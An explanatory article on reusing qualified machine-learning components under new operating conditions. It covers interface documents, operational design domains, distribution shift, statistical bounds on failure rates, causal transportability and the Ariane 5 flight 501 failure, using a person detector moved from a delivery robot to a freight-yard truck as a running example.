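# Reusing AI Components Outside the Conditions They Were Qualified For

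## What it means to reuse a qualified AI component

Reusing an AI component means taking a trained model, or a module that contains one, from the system in which it passed its tests and building it into another. For example, a carmaker might put last year's pedestrian detector into this year's van, or a hospital might buy a diagnostic model that another hospital developed. In each case, someone has to decide how far the original test results apply in the new setting. Engineers faced this problem long before machine learning. The Ariane 5 rocket that broke up on its first flight in 1996 carried navigation software from Ariane 4. Learned components make the problem harder in some ways.

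The terms used here come from ordinary engineering supply chains. A component is the trained model or the module around it. The supplier builds and qualifies the component. The integrator puts it into a larger system and is responsible for that system, including what the component does there. Supplier and integrator are often different companies, but they can be two teams in the same one. Qualification is the tests, analysis and review that someone relied on to accept the component for a stated use. Operating conditions are everything about the surroundings and the host system that can affect how the component performs, from the weather to the height of a camera bracket. The interface document comes with the component and states what the component needs, what it delivers and under which conditions.

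Developers reuse components mostly to save money and time. Shadab and Salado (2020), in *Towards an Interface Description Template for Reusing AI-enabled Systems*, give the standard reason that existing components reduce the cost and risk of developing a new product. For a learned component, the costs include collecting and labelling data, training, and collecting more data for the tests, ideally through a separate team. Repeating all of the testing would lose a good part of the saving, so integrators are tempted to assume that the old qualification still holds.

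### What an ordinary interface document covers

Engineers usually call the interface document an interface control document, or ICD. Shadab and Salado illustrate its level of detail with a system that reports its own temperature. A full description covers the range of temperatures reported, the mapping from temperatures to bits, the protocol that marks where each sequence of bits starts and ends, the voltage differences that represent the bits, and the wires and connector pins that conduct them. It also covers the limits of heat, humidity and electromagnetic noise within which the interface operates.

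Published templates follow the same pattern. The outline for an interface requirements document in NASA's systems engineering handbook has headings for mass, mechanical attachment, fluids, electrical power, signals, data protocols, message timing, and environmental matters such as electromagnetic interference and acoustic noise. ISO's *Space systems* (2024), a standard for the documents that suppliers of spacecraft units prepare for integrators, calls for pin assignments, command lists, grounding diagrams and outline drawings. It excludes performance, functions and quality assurance because technical specifications and other contract documents are presumed to cover them.

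This division of labour is sensible for a pump or a radio, because the other documents can describe the function fairly completely. It is less reliable for software. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells a case that Garlan and colleagues reported in 1995, when they tried to assemble a system from parts designed for reuse. The message protocols did not match, and the developers of several parts had each assumed that their part controlled the program's main event loop. The developers had documented their parts in good faith, but they could not have known which of their unstated assumptions would conflict with someone else's.

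### A detector on a robot and on a truck

Suppose a supplier has built a person detector for a small delivery robot that drives on pavements, and has qualified it for that use. A second company wants to use the same detector in an automated truck in a freight yard. All numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

| | Delivery robot | Freight-yard truck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | 5 km/h | 25 km/h |
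| Camera height | 1 m | 2.5 m |
| Light | mostly daylight | often night |
| Delay from image to brake command | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |

The truck meets the requirements in an ordinary interface document for the detector. It can supply the right voltage, keep the electronics within their temperature range, deliver images of the right size at the right rate and read the messages that come back. Meeting these requirements doesn't show whether the detector will find a person at night from a camera mounted above head height.

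### What differs when behaviour comes from data

Engineers derive the design and tests of a conventional component from a written functional specification. For a learned component, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification is a set of training examples. That specification is always incomplete, since nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that the right response to an input between known examples should lie between the known responses. The report uses "between" loosely and adds that some learning algorithms have trouble meeting the assumption at all. The European aviation safety agency similarly writes in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) that it may be difficult to describe learned behaviour fully by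 passing requirements down from system to part, as aviation normally does.

Away from the examples, even the smoothness assumption gives no reason to trust the component's output, but the component keeps producing it. A detector computes scores for every image, whatever it shows, and reports the regions whose scores exceed a threshold. If it misses a person in the dark, the truck receives an empty list of detections, just as it does when the yard is clear. Shadab and Salado identify the characteristic danger as an AI component that may continue to operate with unintended outputs instead of failing or degrading. Engineers then discover the fault later than they would with a traditional part that signals a malfunction. Conventional software can also fail silently, by delivering wrong values without an alarm, so the difference is one of degree. But an engineer can usually find the limits of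 an input's valid range by reading conventional code, whereas a trained network contains no explicit statement of those limits.

Good test results can hide the problem too. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. It would probably do well if tested on more pictures from the same collection.

One remedy is an alarm for unfamiliar inputs, which the National Academies recommend for each learned component. They also explain that it will never be perfect, because networks tend to learn only the features the training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from the old ones in a respect that never varied during training, the network may represent the two alike, and the alarm then can't detect the difference. Camera height never varied in the robot's training images, so an alarm might miss a change in it.

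### The operational design domain

The usual way to write down where a component should work is the operational design domain, or ODD: an explicit description of the operating conditions for which engineers design a system or component. The idea comes from the car industry. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, adapted it for aviation, and their version is useful here because it separates the whole product from its parts. The product as a whole has an operational domain, a specification of all foreseeable conditions in which it must do its job. Designers then allocate some or all of that domain to each subsystem, each component and finally each model, and every such allocation is an ODD. The parameters typically fall into three groups:

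- environmental ones outside the system, such as wind, brightness or dust
- operational ones inside it, such as speed or pitch angle
- the health of the system, for instance whether the component must cope with a failed sensor

Each parameter has a range of admissible values and, where it matters, a distribution showing how often the values occur.

Their worked example is a component for aircraft take-off. Its ODD covers speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The designers have too little take-off data from below sea level, so the domain of the model inside the component starts at 0 feet. Somebody then installs the component in cargo aircraft, which are heavier and often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, or they missed a requirement that only became apparent in operation, and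 the upper limit should have been about Mach 0.5. The example largely captures the problem of reuse, though the missing condition here was only a wrong value for a parameter already on the list.

The problem is worse when the ODD omits the relevant parameter. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that fall within the ODD on every listed parameter but that engineers would have placed outside it had they listed one more. For example, if the person detector's ODD specified lighting, rain and speed but not camera height, it could include the truck. Stefani and colleagues (2026) report that European guidance requires applicants for certification to show that the ODD is complete, meaning verification across all relevant operating conditions. How to write down the ODD is less settled. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes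 a tabular language for this, on the grounds that developers have no further guidance on these concepts.

A component may also perform unevenly within its operational design domain (ODD). For example, an ODD that includes night may be based on only a few hundred night images and many thousands taken by day. *CUBICS* (2026), a proposal for estimating how safety-relevant learned components perform, therefore divides the ODD into separate situations by weather, lighting and similar factors.

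### What a move can change

Most problems involve distribution shift, a difference between the data a supplier used to train or test a component and the data the component receives in use. The term covers several kinds of change, which need different remedies.

The most obvious change is in the inputs. Night images are darker and noisier than day images. Camera height also matters, because on flat ground the horizon in an image lies at the height of the lens. From a camera at 1 m, an adult's head and shoulders appear above the horizon. From 2.5 m, the whole body appears below it, against tarmac, though the correct label is still "person". The National Academies give the example of a robot trained to grasp objects, whose success rate dropped drastically when the scene or the shape of its gripper changed.

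How common each kind of case is, known as its base rate, can also change. Learning methods tend to achieve a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases, so errors increase wherever those cases become common. The National Academies say this happens frequently when a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital is moved to a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Base rates matter even if the component's accuracy on each kind of image stays the same. Suppose a detector raises an alarm on 95% of images that contain a person and on 1% of those that don't. If one pavement image in ten contains a person, 1,000 images yield 95 correct alarms and 9 false ones. If one yard image in a thousand contains a person, 100,000 images yield 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct falls from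 91% to about 9%. A yard manager tired of needless stops may well ask for a higher alarm threshold, which would make the detector miss more people.

Sometimes the relation between the input and the correct answer changes. The robot's supplier might have told its annotators to ignore people sitting in vehicles, because they never walk into the robot's path. In a freight yard, the truck should stop for a worker who is about to climb down from a forklift. The correct answer could differ even for an identical picture, so extra images from the yard won't help until somebody labels them by the new rule.

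Reuse can also change the host system. New sensors or preprocessing alter the data the model receives, and Shadab and Salado warn that a component may appear to work well on data in a new encoding but later behave unexpectedly. Kaakai and colleagues treat a model and its pre- and post-processing as one constituent, which suggests that an integrator who takes only the model leaves out part of what the supplier tested. The right alarm threshold depends on the host, and the supplier may have set it for a robot that only pauses on a false alarm, whereas the truck would brake hard with a load. People are part of the host too, and a supervisor who could step in on the pavement may be absent in the yard. Shaw argues that the confidence engineers require should rise with the consequences of failure and the degree of automation, and she warns that successful products tend to accumulate new responsibilities.

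A component can be unsafe in a new setting even if it performs exactly as it did before. Suppose the detector works as well in the yard as on the pavement, and still takes 0.3 seconds from image to brake command. In that time the robot, at 5 km/h (1.39 metres per second), travels about 0.4 m, while the truck, at 25 km/h (6.94 metres per second), travels about 2.1 m before its brakes begin to act. A safety margin of 1 m covers the robot's delay but not the truck's. At equal deceleration, braking distance also grows with the square of speed, so the truck's is 25 times the robot's. No accuracy test on yard images would reveal the problem, because the detector's answers are as good as before. The integrator has to check the delay against the truck's speed, so the delay has to be in the interface document.

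### Drift and misuse

Conditions can also change around a component that stays in place, as when lenses age, a yard introduces new work clothing, or winter comes. This is called drift, and the resulting data mismatch may look exactly like one caused by moving the component. With reuse, however, an integrator decides to install the component on a known date and can read the documents and run tests beforehand. Drift has no such starting point, so engineers have to watch for it during operation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes this as the job of monitoring, which is to make sure that the design assumptions stay valid for as long as the system runs.

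Deliberate misuse is a separate problem, and EASA lists it apart from data drift among the things operators should detect after deployment. A better interface document would not stop someone who knowingly runs a component beyond its stated limits or puts stickers on signs to fool a vision system, because that person does not lack information. But if the documents for the freight-yard truck's detector never mention camera height, speed or night use, the truck's integrator has broken no stated limit and has no particular reason to think the qualification has lapsed.

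## What theory says about carrying test results to new conditions

The supplier of the pavement robot's person detector can report how many people appeared in its tests and how many it missed. The integrator of the freight-yard truck needs to know what those counts imply about the detector's performance in the yard. There is a definite statistical answer if the yard contains the same conditions as the pavement in different proportions. If the yard contains new conditions, or a different rule for what counts as a correct detection, the answer depends on assumptions that the supplier's test data cannot confirm.

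### What failure-free tests establish

Suppose the detector encountered a person in each of 3,000 independent tests and missed nobody. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate were q, the chance of passing all 3,000 tests would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when q is about 0.001. With a higher failure rate, the chance of this clean record would be less than 5%, so 0.001 is the 95% upper confidence bound. For n tests the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is about 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without a complication.

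Safety engineers reason the same way. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) report that the computer-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands. They also list the assumptions that IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, attaches to such claims. The tests must follow the same distribution as the demands in operation and be independent of one another, and the testers must have an adequate way to detect any failure.

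Images from a camera can easily fail to be independent tests. At 30 images per second, a camera records 3,000 images in 100 seconds, and they may all show the same pedestrian. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive bounds for failure-free tests without assuming independence, by including the assessor's doubts about it in the calculation. For a reused component, though, the assumption about the distribution is the most obviously doubtful.

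### When the mix of conditions changes

Sort all encounters into conditions that don't overlap, such as day and night. Let t be a condition's share of the tests, u its share of the new use, and r the detector's failure rate within that condition. The premise is that r stays the same after the move. Then:

old rate = t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + …

new rate = u₁r₁ + u₂r₂ + … = (u₁/t₁) × t₁r₁ + (u₂/t₂) × t₂r₂ + …

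Let w be the largest of the ratios u/t. Replacing every ratio with w cannot lower the sum, so the new rate is at most w times the old rate. Multiplying any upper bound on the old rate by w therefore gives an upper bound on the new rate with the same confidence.

For the truck, with invented numbers again, the shares might look like this:

| | Tests | Share of tests | Share of yard use | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
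| Day | 2,940 | 98% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Night | 60 | 2% | 40% | 20 |

Here w is 20, so the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.02. The integrator can therefore claim at most one miss in 50 encounters, where the supplier could claim at most one in 1,000.

This is a worst case, which the detector would approach only if nearly all of its failures happened at night. If it failed equally often by day and by night, the new mix would not change its failure rate. Sixty night tests are too few to distinguish these possibilities. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest another way to view the bound, by counting the tests that remain relevant. Dividing 3,000 by 20 leaves 150 tests in the yard's proportions, 60 at night and 90 by day, and 3/150 is again 0.02. The other 2,850 daytime tests contribute nothing to the bound.

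The integrator can check the result by bounding day and night separately. The 3/n rule gives 0.05 for the night tests and about 0.001 for the day tests. Weighting these by the yard's mix gives 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.001, or about 0.021, which is close to the first answer. But each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with only about 90% confidence. To be 95% confident of both, the integrator would need a 97.5% bound for each, which changes the 3 in the rule to 3.7 and raises the total to about 0.025.

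Bishop and Povyakalo avoid this penalty by using a single confidence region for all the rates. It contains every combination of day and night rates under which a clean record would have had at least a 5% chance. The region excludes the combination in which both rates are at their separate limits, because a clean record would then have had a chance of only 5% of 5%, or one in 400. In the worst combination in the region, all the failures happen at night, which gives a bound of about 0.02.

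Relatively few extra tests on the under-tested condition bring the bound back down. Another 1,140 clean night tests would bring the night total to 1,200, which is 40% of 3,000, and the bound would return to 0.001. Bishop and Povyakalo give a more extreme example with five classes of demand, in which the rarest class received only six of 3,000 tests. If that class's share of demands grows from 0.2% to 10.2%, w is 51 and the bound rises from 0.001 to about 0.05. Solving the problem exactly gives 0.04, so the shortcut is somewhat pessimistic when a class has so few tests. With 300 extra clean tests on the rare class, the bound is 0.0022.

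Their subject was protection systems for nuclear plants, but the arithmetic is the same however the software was produced. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the same idea of an operational profile, the distribution of inputs in use, to learned classifiers. They measure reliability as the probability of misclassification per random input. Since the profile determines which inputs are likely, the same classifier can have a different reliability figure in each use. They also report that testing against an operational profile was long established for conventional software but still at an early stage for learned components, with only two recent works doing it explicitly.

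### Conditions that nobody tested or listed

Suppose the supplier had run no night tests. The night ratio would then be 40% divided by zero, and the test record could not rule out a detector that misses everyone in the dark. Because night makes up 40% of the use, the tests would guarantee only that the overall failure rate is below about 40%. More daytime tests would not noticeably lower that figure.

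A factor missing from the list of conditions causes the same problem but is harder to notice. All 60 night tests used a camera at a height of 1 m. If height affects detection, the failure rate at night from 2.5 m differs from the rate at 1 m, and the assumption that rates within each condition stay the same is false. If the supplier had divided the tests by height as well as light, the table would have had a row for "night, 2.5 m" with no tests, and the ratio for that row would have been infinite. Leaving height off the list hides this, so the integrator calculates a bound of 0.02 that has no basis.

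Listing more factors is the obvious response, but it can weaken the bound. Suppose 57 of the night tests took place under street lamps and three in unlit places, and that half of the truck's night work is in unlit parts of the yard. Unlit night is then 0.1% of the tests and 20% of the use, so w is 200 and the bound is 0.2. Splitting conditions more finely can never lower w, since the ratio for any condition is an average of the ratios of its parts. The integrator can get a respectable bound from a coarse list, but the premise is doubtful. Adding detail makes the premise easier to believe but leaves many rows with few tests or none, so the bound may be useless. The test results alone can't settle how detailed the list should be, so someone who knows the sensor and the task has to judge.

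### Comparing the inputs directly

Another approach does without a list of conditions and compares the two sets of inputs directly. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of this type. It applies to any yes-or-no classifier from a given family, such as all networks with a certain architecture, and it has the form:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½ × divergence + sampling term + λ

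The supplier's tests estimate the error in the old setting. The divergence is based on how often two classifiers from the family disagree. For each pair, the share of inputs on which they disagree may differ between the old setting and the new one, and the divergence is twice the largest such difference across all pairs. Estimating it requires images from both settings but no labels. A closely related measure is easy to estimate in practice, by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and checking how well it succeeds.

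The sampling term allows for estimating the divergence from a finite number of inputs. In full it is

4 × √((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

where m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each setting, δ the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d the family's VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the family can produce. With d = 100, 100,000 images from each setting and 95% confidence, the term is already about 0.63. Deep networks typically have VC dimensions far above 100, and the term then exceeds 1, which no error rate can do anyway.

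λ is the combined error, old plus new, of the single classifier in the family that does best on both settings together. It covers the possibility that no classifier could satisfy both. Take the worker sitting in a forklift, whom the robot's annotators ignored and for whom the truck must stop. Suppose that in 5% of images the only person is seated in a vehicle, on the pavement and in the yard alike, and that the images are otherwise the same. The divergence is zero, because the inputs haven't changed. But on that 5% of images every classifier is wrong by one rule or the other, so λ is at least 0.05.

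λ is the term that nobody can measure without labels from the new setting, since half of it is an error rate there. And an integrator who had those labels could simply run the detector on the labelled images and count its mistakes. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as an assumption, which is often reasonable when people in both settings agree about the right answers.

The divergence can also be large because of harmless differences between the two sets of images. A network could probably tell the robot's images from the truck's by the position of the horizon alone. If the model family is rich enough to use that difference, the divergence is close to its maximum and the bound permits any error rate, even if the detector itself works well with the higher camera. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for calculating a figure to put in an interface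 document. A low divergence is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the divergence is zero in the forklift example.

### Models that tie on the old test

Reweighting and the domain bound both start from an error rate in the old setting. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that this rate may determine little about a model's behaviour elsewhere. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The models may have learned different things that the test doesn't detect, so arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one the developer gets.

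Underspecification differs from the problem with the system that used snow to tell bears from dogs. That shortcut improved scores on the training pictures, so other models trained on them would tend to share the defect. With underspecification, a sound model and an unsound one could both fit the data and get the same score.

One of the paper's examples is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data can be used to estimate only that difference. A β of 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with D = 2. Both fit the first weeks perfectly, but the epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once in the first case and less than 5% in the second.

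The paper also gives a theoretical result for a simplified neural network whose first layer of weights is random and whose second layer is trained. In the limit of large networks and large datasets, two such networks with different random first layers have the same error on the original distribution, but the functions they compute are nearly as different as that error allows. For either network, there is a small shift of the inputs that roughly triples its error and barely affects the other's. This is a worst-case shift, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary change of site would have such an effect.

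Their experiments are better evidence about ordinary changes, and the results varied with the type of change. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. On the standard test, the copies scored 75.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. On images with altered brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Scores on the standard test did not reliably predict which copies would do well on the corrupted images.

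In the case closest to reuse, D'Amour and colleagues tested ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The models were identical except for the random start of their final training stage. Their AUROC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two of the models had almost the same calibration (the match between predicted and actual frequencies of disease) on all four familiar cameras, but markedly different calibration on the fifth. The new-camera set had only 287 images, but sampling noise was an unlikely explanation for the wider spread, according to their statistical test (p = 0.007).

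Reweighting still works despite underspecification for conditions that were tested, because it uses one fixed model's failure counts in each condition. The problem is the untested conditions, which are the empty rows of the table. Experience with a sister model in the yard is poor evidence about this one, even if the two performed equally well in qualification. The same goes for a new version that the supplier retrained on the same data with the same code. An integrator who retrains the detector on a few yard images also gets a different model, and has to check again which old results still apply.

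### Causal assumptions that license a transfer

If test data can't show that a failure rate will stay the same under new conditions, that conclusion has to rest on assumptions. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) set out to state exactly which assumptions are needed. They observe that researchers usually list the threats to generalising a result but seldom the conditions that would justify it, preferring "to declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Their theory uses a diagram to state the assumptions explicitly.

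Their opening example is a medical trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. The population of New York is older. The natural step is to weight the age-specific effects by New York's age distribution:

effect in New York = sum over ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of that age in New York)

This has the same form as the reweighting of failure rates and needs the same premise, that people of a given age respond alike in both cities. Suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and that skill is correlated with age but doesn't affect the response. If New Yorkers differ in skill only because they learn languages earlier, the two cities have the same mix of ages, so the Los Angeles result applies without adjustment and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If they differ because they are older, the result does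 need adjusting, but the recorded data can look identical in the two cases.

The same problem can arise with a detector. Suppose the supplier sorted its tests by clock time instead of light, and the detector misses 0.1% of people in the light and 2% in the dark. The tests took place in summer, when only one evening image in ten was dark, so the failure rate for "evening" was 0.29%. In the yard it is winter and nine evening images in ten are dark, which makes the rate 1.81%. An integrator who reweights the test results by the yard's share of evening work will still underestimate the evening failure rate by a factor of about six, because the mix of light and dark images within "evening" has changed.

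Pearl and Bareinboim represent such differences with a selection diagram. This is a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, plus an extra node pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. Leaving out an extra node assumes that the variable's mechanism is the same in both. A set of measured factors is S-admissible, meaning it is sufficient for transferring the result, if fixing those factors and the treatment blocks every path between the extra nodes and the outcome. Among cases with the same factors and treatment, the outcome then doesn't depend on which population a case came from. For the detector, light level may meet this condition, but clock time does not. If camera height has also changed and affects detection, light level is no longer sufficient on its own.

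The correct weights can depend on what the component does. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a drug that works partly by changing a measurable marker, such as cholesterol. They show that the correct weights are then how often each marker level occurs among people in the new population who take the drug, provided nothing unmeasured influences both the treatment and the marker. The truck is a similar case if it slows down whenever the detector raises an alarm, because its speed, and so the blur in the next images, depends partly on earlier detections. If the integrator logged the shares of conditions while a human drove the truck, those shares could be the wrong weights.

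Their theory mainly concerns the effects of treatments, though they note that it can also carry ordinary statistical findings from one population to another. Its main drawback is that somebody has to know where the two settings differ. If the analyst attaches an extra node to every variable, nothing transfers. They acknowledge that this knowledge may be only partly available, and defend the method as a way of finding out what one would need to know. A diagram with a few boxes for light, height and clothing simplifies a camera image made of millions of pixels, but an integrator who knows the yard can see the simplification on paper and object to it.

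### What a change in prevalence does to alarms

Diagnostic models show why it matters which mechanism stays fixed. Suppose a model detects 90% of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). A referral hospital, where 7% of patients have the disease, qualifies it. A screening clinic, where 1% have it, then adopts it. Among 10,000 patients at each place, the results would be:

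| | Referral hospital | Screening clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the disease | 700 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 630 | 90 |
| False alarms | 465 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 58% | 15% |
| Share of all patients misclassified | 5.4% | 5.1% |

As with the detector in the yard, a far smaller share of the model's alarms are correct, even though its overall error rate falls slightly. The reweighting bound does not reveal this drop because it limits the overall failure rate, while the share of correct alarms is a ratio of two quantities that changed by different amounts. At the same sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of about 99.3% in the clinic for 58% of its alarms to be correct again.

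The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places. In causal terms, it assumes that the disease produces the appearance of the scan and that only the frequency of the disease has changed, which statisticians call label shift. The assumption would fail if, say, the referral hospital's patients had more advanced disease that was easier to see. Sensitivity would then be lower at the clinic as well.

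For other tasks the opposite assumption, covariate shift, is more natural. Under it, the kinds of input become more or less frequent while the right answer for each input stays the same. A score that correctly meant "70% likely to be a person" would then keep its meaning after the move, but sensitivity and specificity could both change. The two assumptions generally can't both hold, because if the appearance of each class and the meaning of each image both stayed fixed, prevalence could not change either. An integrator who reads "sensitivity 90%" in an interface document has to decide whether that figure carries over, and can't tell from the figure alone.

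### Worst cases when the assumptions are not enough

An integrator often knows some of the mechanisms that stay the same, but too few to calculate the new error rate. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) extends the theory to this case. The aim is to find the highest error rate in the new setting under any causal model that agrees with both the data from the old settings and the assumptions in the selection diagram. The earlier figure of about 40% for untested night driving is a simple bound of this kind. The paper gives a general method for estimating such bounds, using neural networks that share parameters wherever two settings share a mechanism in the diagram. It also gives a procedure for training a classifier to make this worst-case error rate as low as possible.

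Their illustration uses synthetic data, with twelve yes-or-no inputs, two old settings and one new one:

| Classifier | Old setting 1 | Old setting 2 | New setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses an input whose noise level changes | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Uses only the direct causes of the label | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Uses an effect of the label with a stable mechanism | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Test results favor the first classifier, which does best in both old settings but no better than chance in the new one, because it depends on an input that is almost free of noise in the old settings and pure noise in the new one. A cautious designer might restrict the model to direct causes of the label, which would give a steady error rate of 20%. The third classifier has a lower error rate than that in all three settings, although it relies on a consequence of the label and was never the best in testing. A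 designer would have to know in advance that the mechanism it relies on is stable to prefer it.

Success at two sites is therefore limited evidence about a third, at least if the third differs in something the first two share. Jalaldoust and colleagues point out that more data from the old settings would not reduce the remaining uncertainty, because it comes from the range of new settings compatible with the assumptions. For the truck, a diagram in which a higher camera may alter the images in any way would allow a very high error rate. The integrator could lower that maximum by arguing that some part of the process is unchanged, such as that the same sensor produces the same noise in the dark, or by collecting images in the yard.

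## What accident investigations found about reused components

In the well-documented case of Ariane 5, engineers relied on old results under new conditions. The two navigation units on Ariane 5's first launch were nearly identical to a model that had worked well on Ariane 4, but both shut down within 40 seconds of liftoff.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path at an altitude of about 3,700 m, broke up and exploded. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Le Lann (1996) put the loss at 1.9 billion French francs (about $370 million) and the programme delay at one year. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency appointed a nine-member inquiry board, whose chairman, Lions (1996), published its findings in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*.

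The failure began in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers. It sends the results to the on-board computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Their design, particularly the software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

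Part of that software, the alignment function, prepares the unit before launch by working out which way is down and which way is north. It needs a stationary launcher, so its results mean nothing after lift-off. It still ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement more than ten years old. On early Ariane rockets, keeping the function running let controllers restart a countdown stopped in its last few seconds without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need the feature, but the developers kept it for commonality. The board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

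The alignment function calculates a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4's trajectory, the value stayed below the limit by an adequate margin, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The value exceeded the limit in the standby unit 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, about ten seconds before the alignment function would have switched itself off. The code had no protection against the resulting conversion error, so the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required for any such exception. The active unit shut down the same way about 0.05 seconds later.

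The active unit then sent a diagnostic bit pattern to the on-board computer, which processed it as flight data and commanded a large correction for a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, aerodynamic forces separated the boosters from the main stage, and the self-destruct system fired.

The designers of the shutdown rule had random hardware faults in mind, for which it makes sense to switch off the faulty unit and rely on the other. Having two units didn't help on flight 501 because neither had a hardware fault and both ran the same code on the same motion. A second copy of the freight-yard truck's person detector would similarly be poor protection against a person whom the first copy misses in the dark.

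### Why nobody noticed the limit

The developers had looked for this kind of error. They wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80%, so they did not protect every conversion. They analysed which operations could fail, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to this. The source code did not mention the justification, and the project had a great deal of other documentation, so the board concluded that the assumption was "obscured, though not deliberately" from outside reviewers.

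An outside reviewer would also have needed the Ariane 5 trajectory data, but the partners had agreed to leave it out of the unit's requirements and specification. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables.

The tests had the same gap, because nobody tested the unit with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Engineers did test it rigorously for environmental factors, beyond the levels they expected on Ariane 5, and an ordinary interface document covers such conditions well. They could have run the missing test on the ground by feeding simulated acceleration signals into the electronics and rotating the unit on a turntable, and the board was confident that this would have exposed the fault.

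There was a second chance in the closed-loop simulations, in which the steering commands feed back into the simulated flight. The project had originally decided to include the real units' electronics and software, but in 1992 it replaced them with software models. The engineers gave four reasons:

- the units should count as fully qualified already
- the facility could not generate test signals precise enough for the navigation software
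- only a model could simulate failures of the unit
- the facility's simulation advanced in steps of 6 milliseconds and the unit in steps of 1 millisecond

The board called these arguments technically valid but still thought the decision risky, because it relied on the unit's separate qualification, or its previous use on Ariane 4, to show that the unit would work in this system. The board would have accepted a less precise simulation if it included the real equipment. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the simulations did not account for the alignment function, so they could hardly have revealed a fault there.

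The reweighting calculation would have no tests in its row for a fast build-up of horizontal velocity, no matter how many times Ariane 4 had flown.

### The declaration of limitation

The board also criticised the unit's specification for omitting operational restrictions that arose from how the developers had built the unit. It wanted a "declaration of limitation" stating such restrictions to be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and believed that one would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

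This seems plausible, but only if the integrator had also done some work. The supplier could have listed the three unprotected conversions and their numerical limits without knowing anything about the new rocket, because the analysis of the seven variables already existed. But the horizontal bias is an internal quantity, and nobody had fully analysed what values it could take after lift-off. The integrator would have had to simulate the unit on the new trajectory to check whether the bias stayed under 32,767. A declaration would have given someone a reason to run that simulation.

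ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* reprints the board's advice to suppliers and reviewers. Suppliers should make all restrictions on the use of equipment explicit for a review board, and specifications and test requirements should include trajectory data. Reviewers should identify every implicit assumption in the code and its justification documents about the values the equipment provides, and check these assumptions against the restrictions on use. They should also verify the range of every internal or communicated variable. The board asked that justification documents receive the same attention as code, and that outside reviewers consider the substance of arguments instead of checking that a verification was done. In response, ESA promised a more systematic exchange of information, with the behaviour of equipment reported upwards to the system's engineers and its intended use in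 flight reported downwards.

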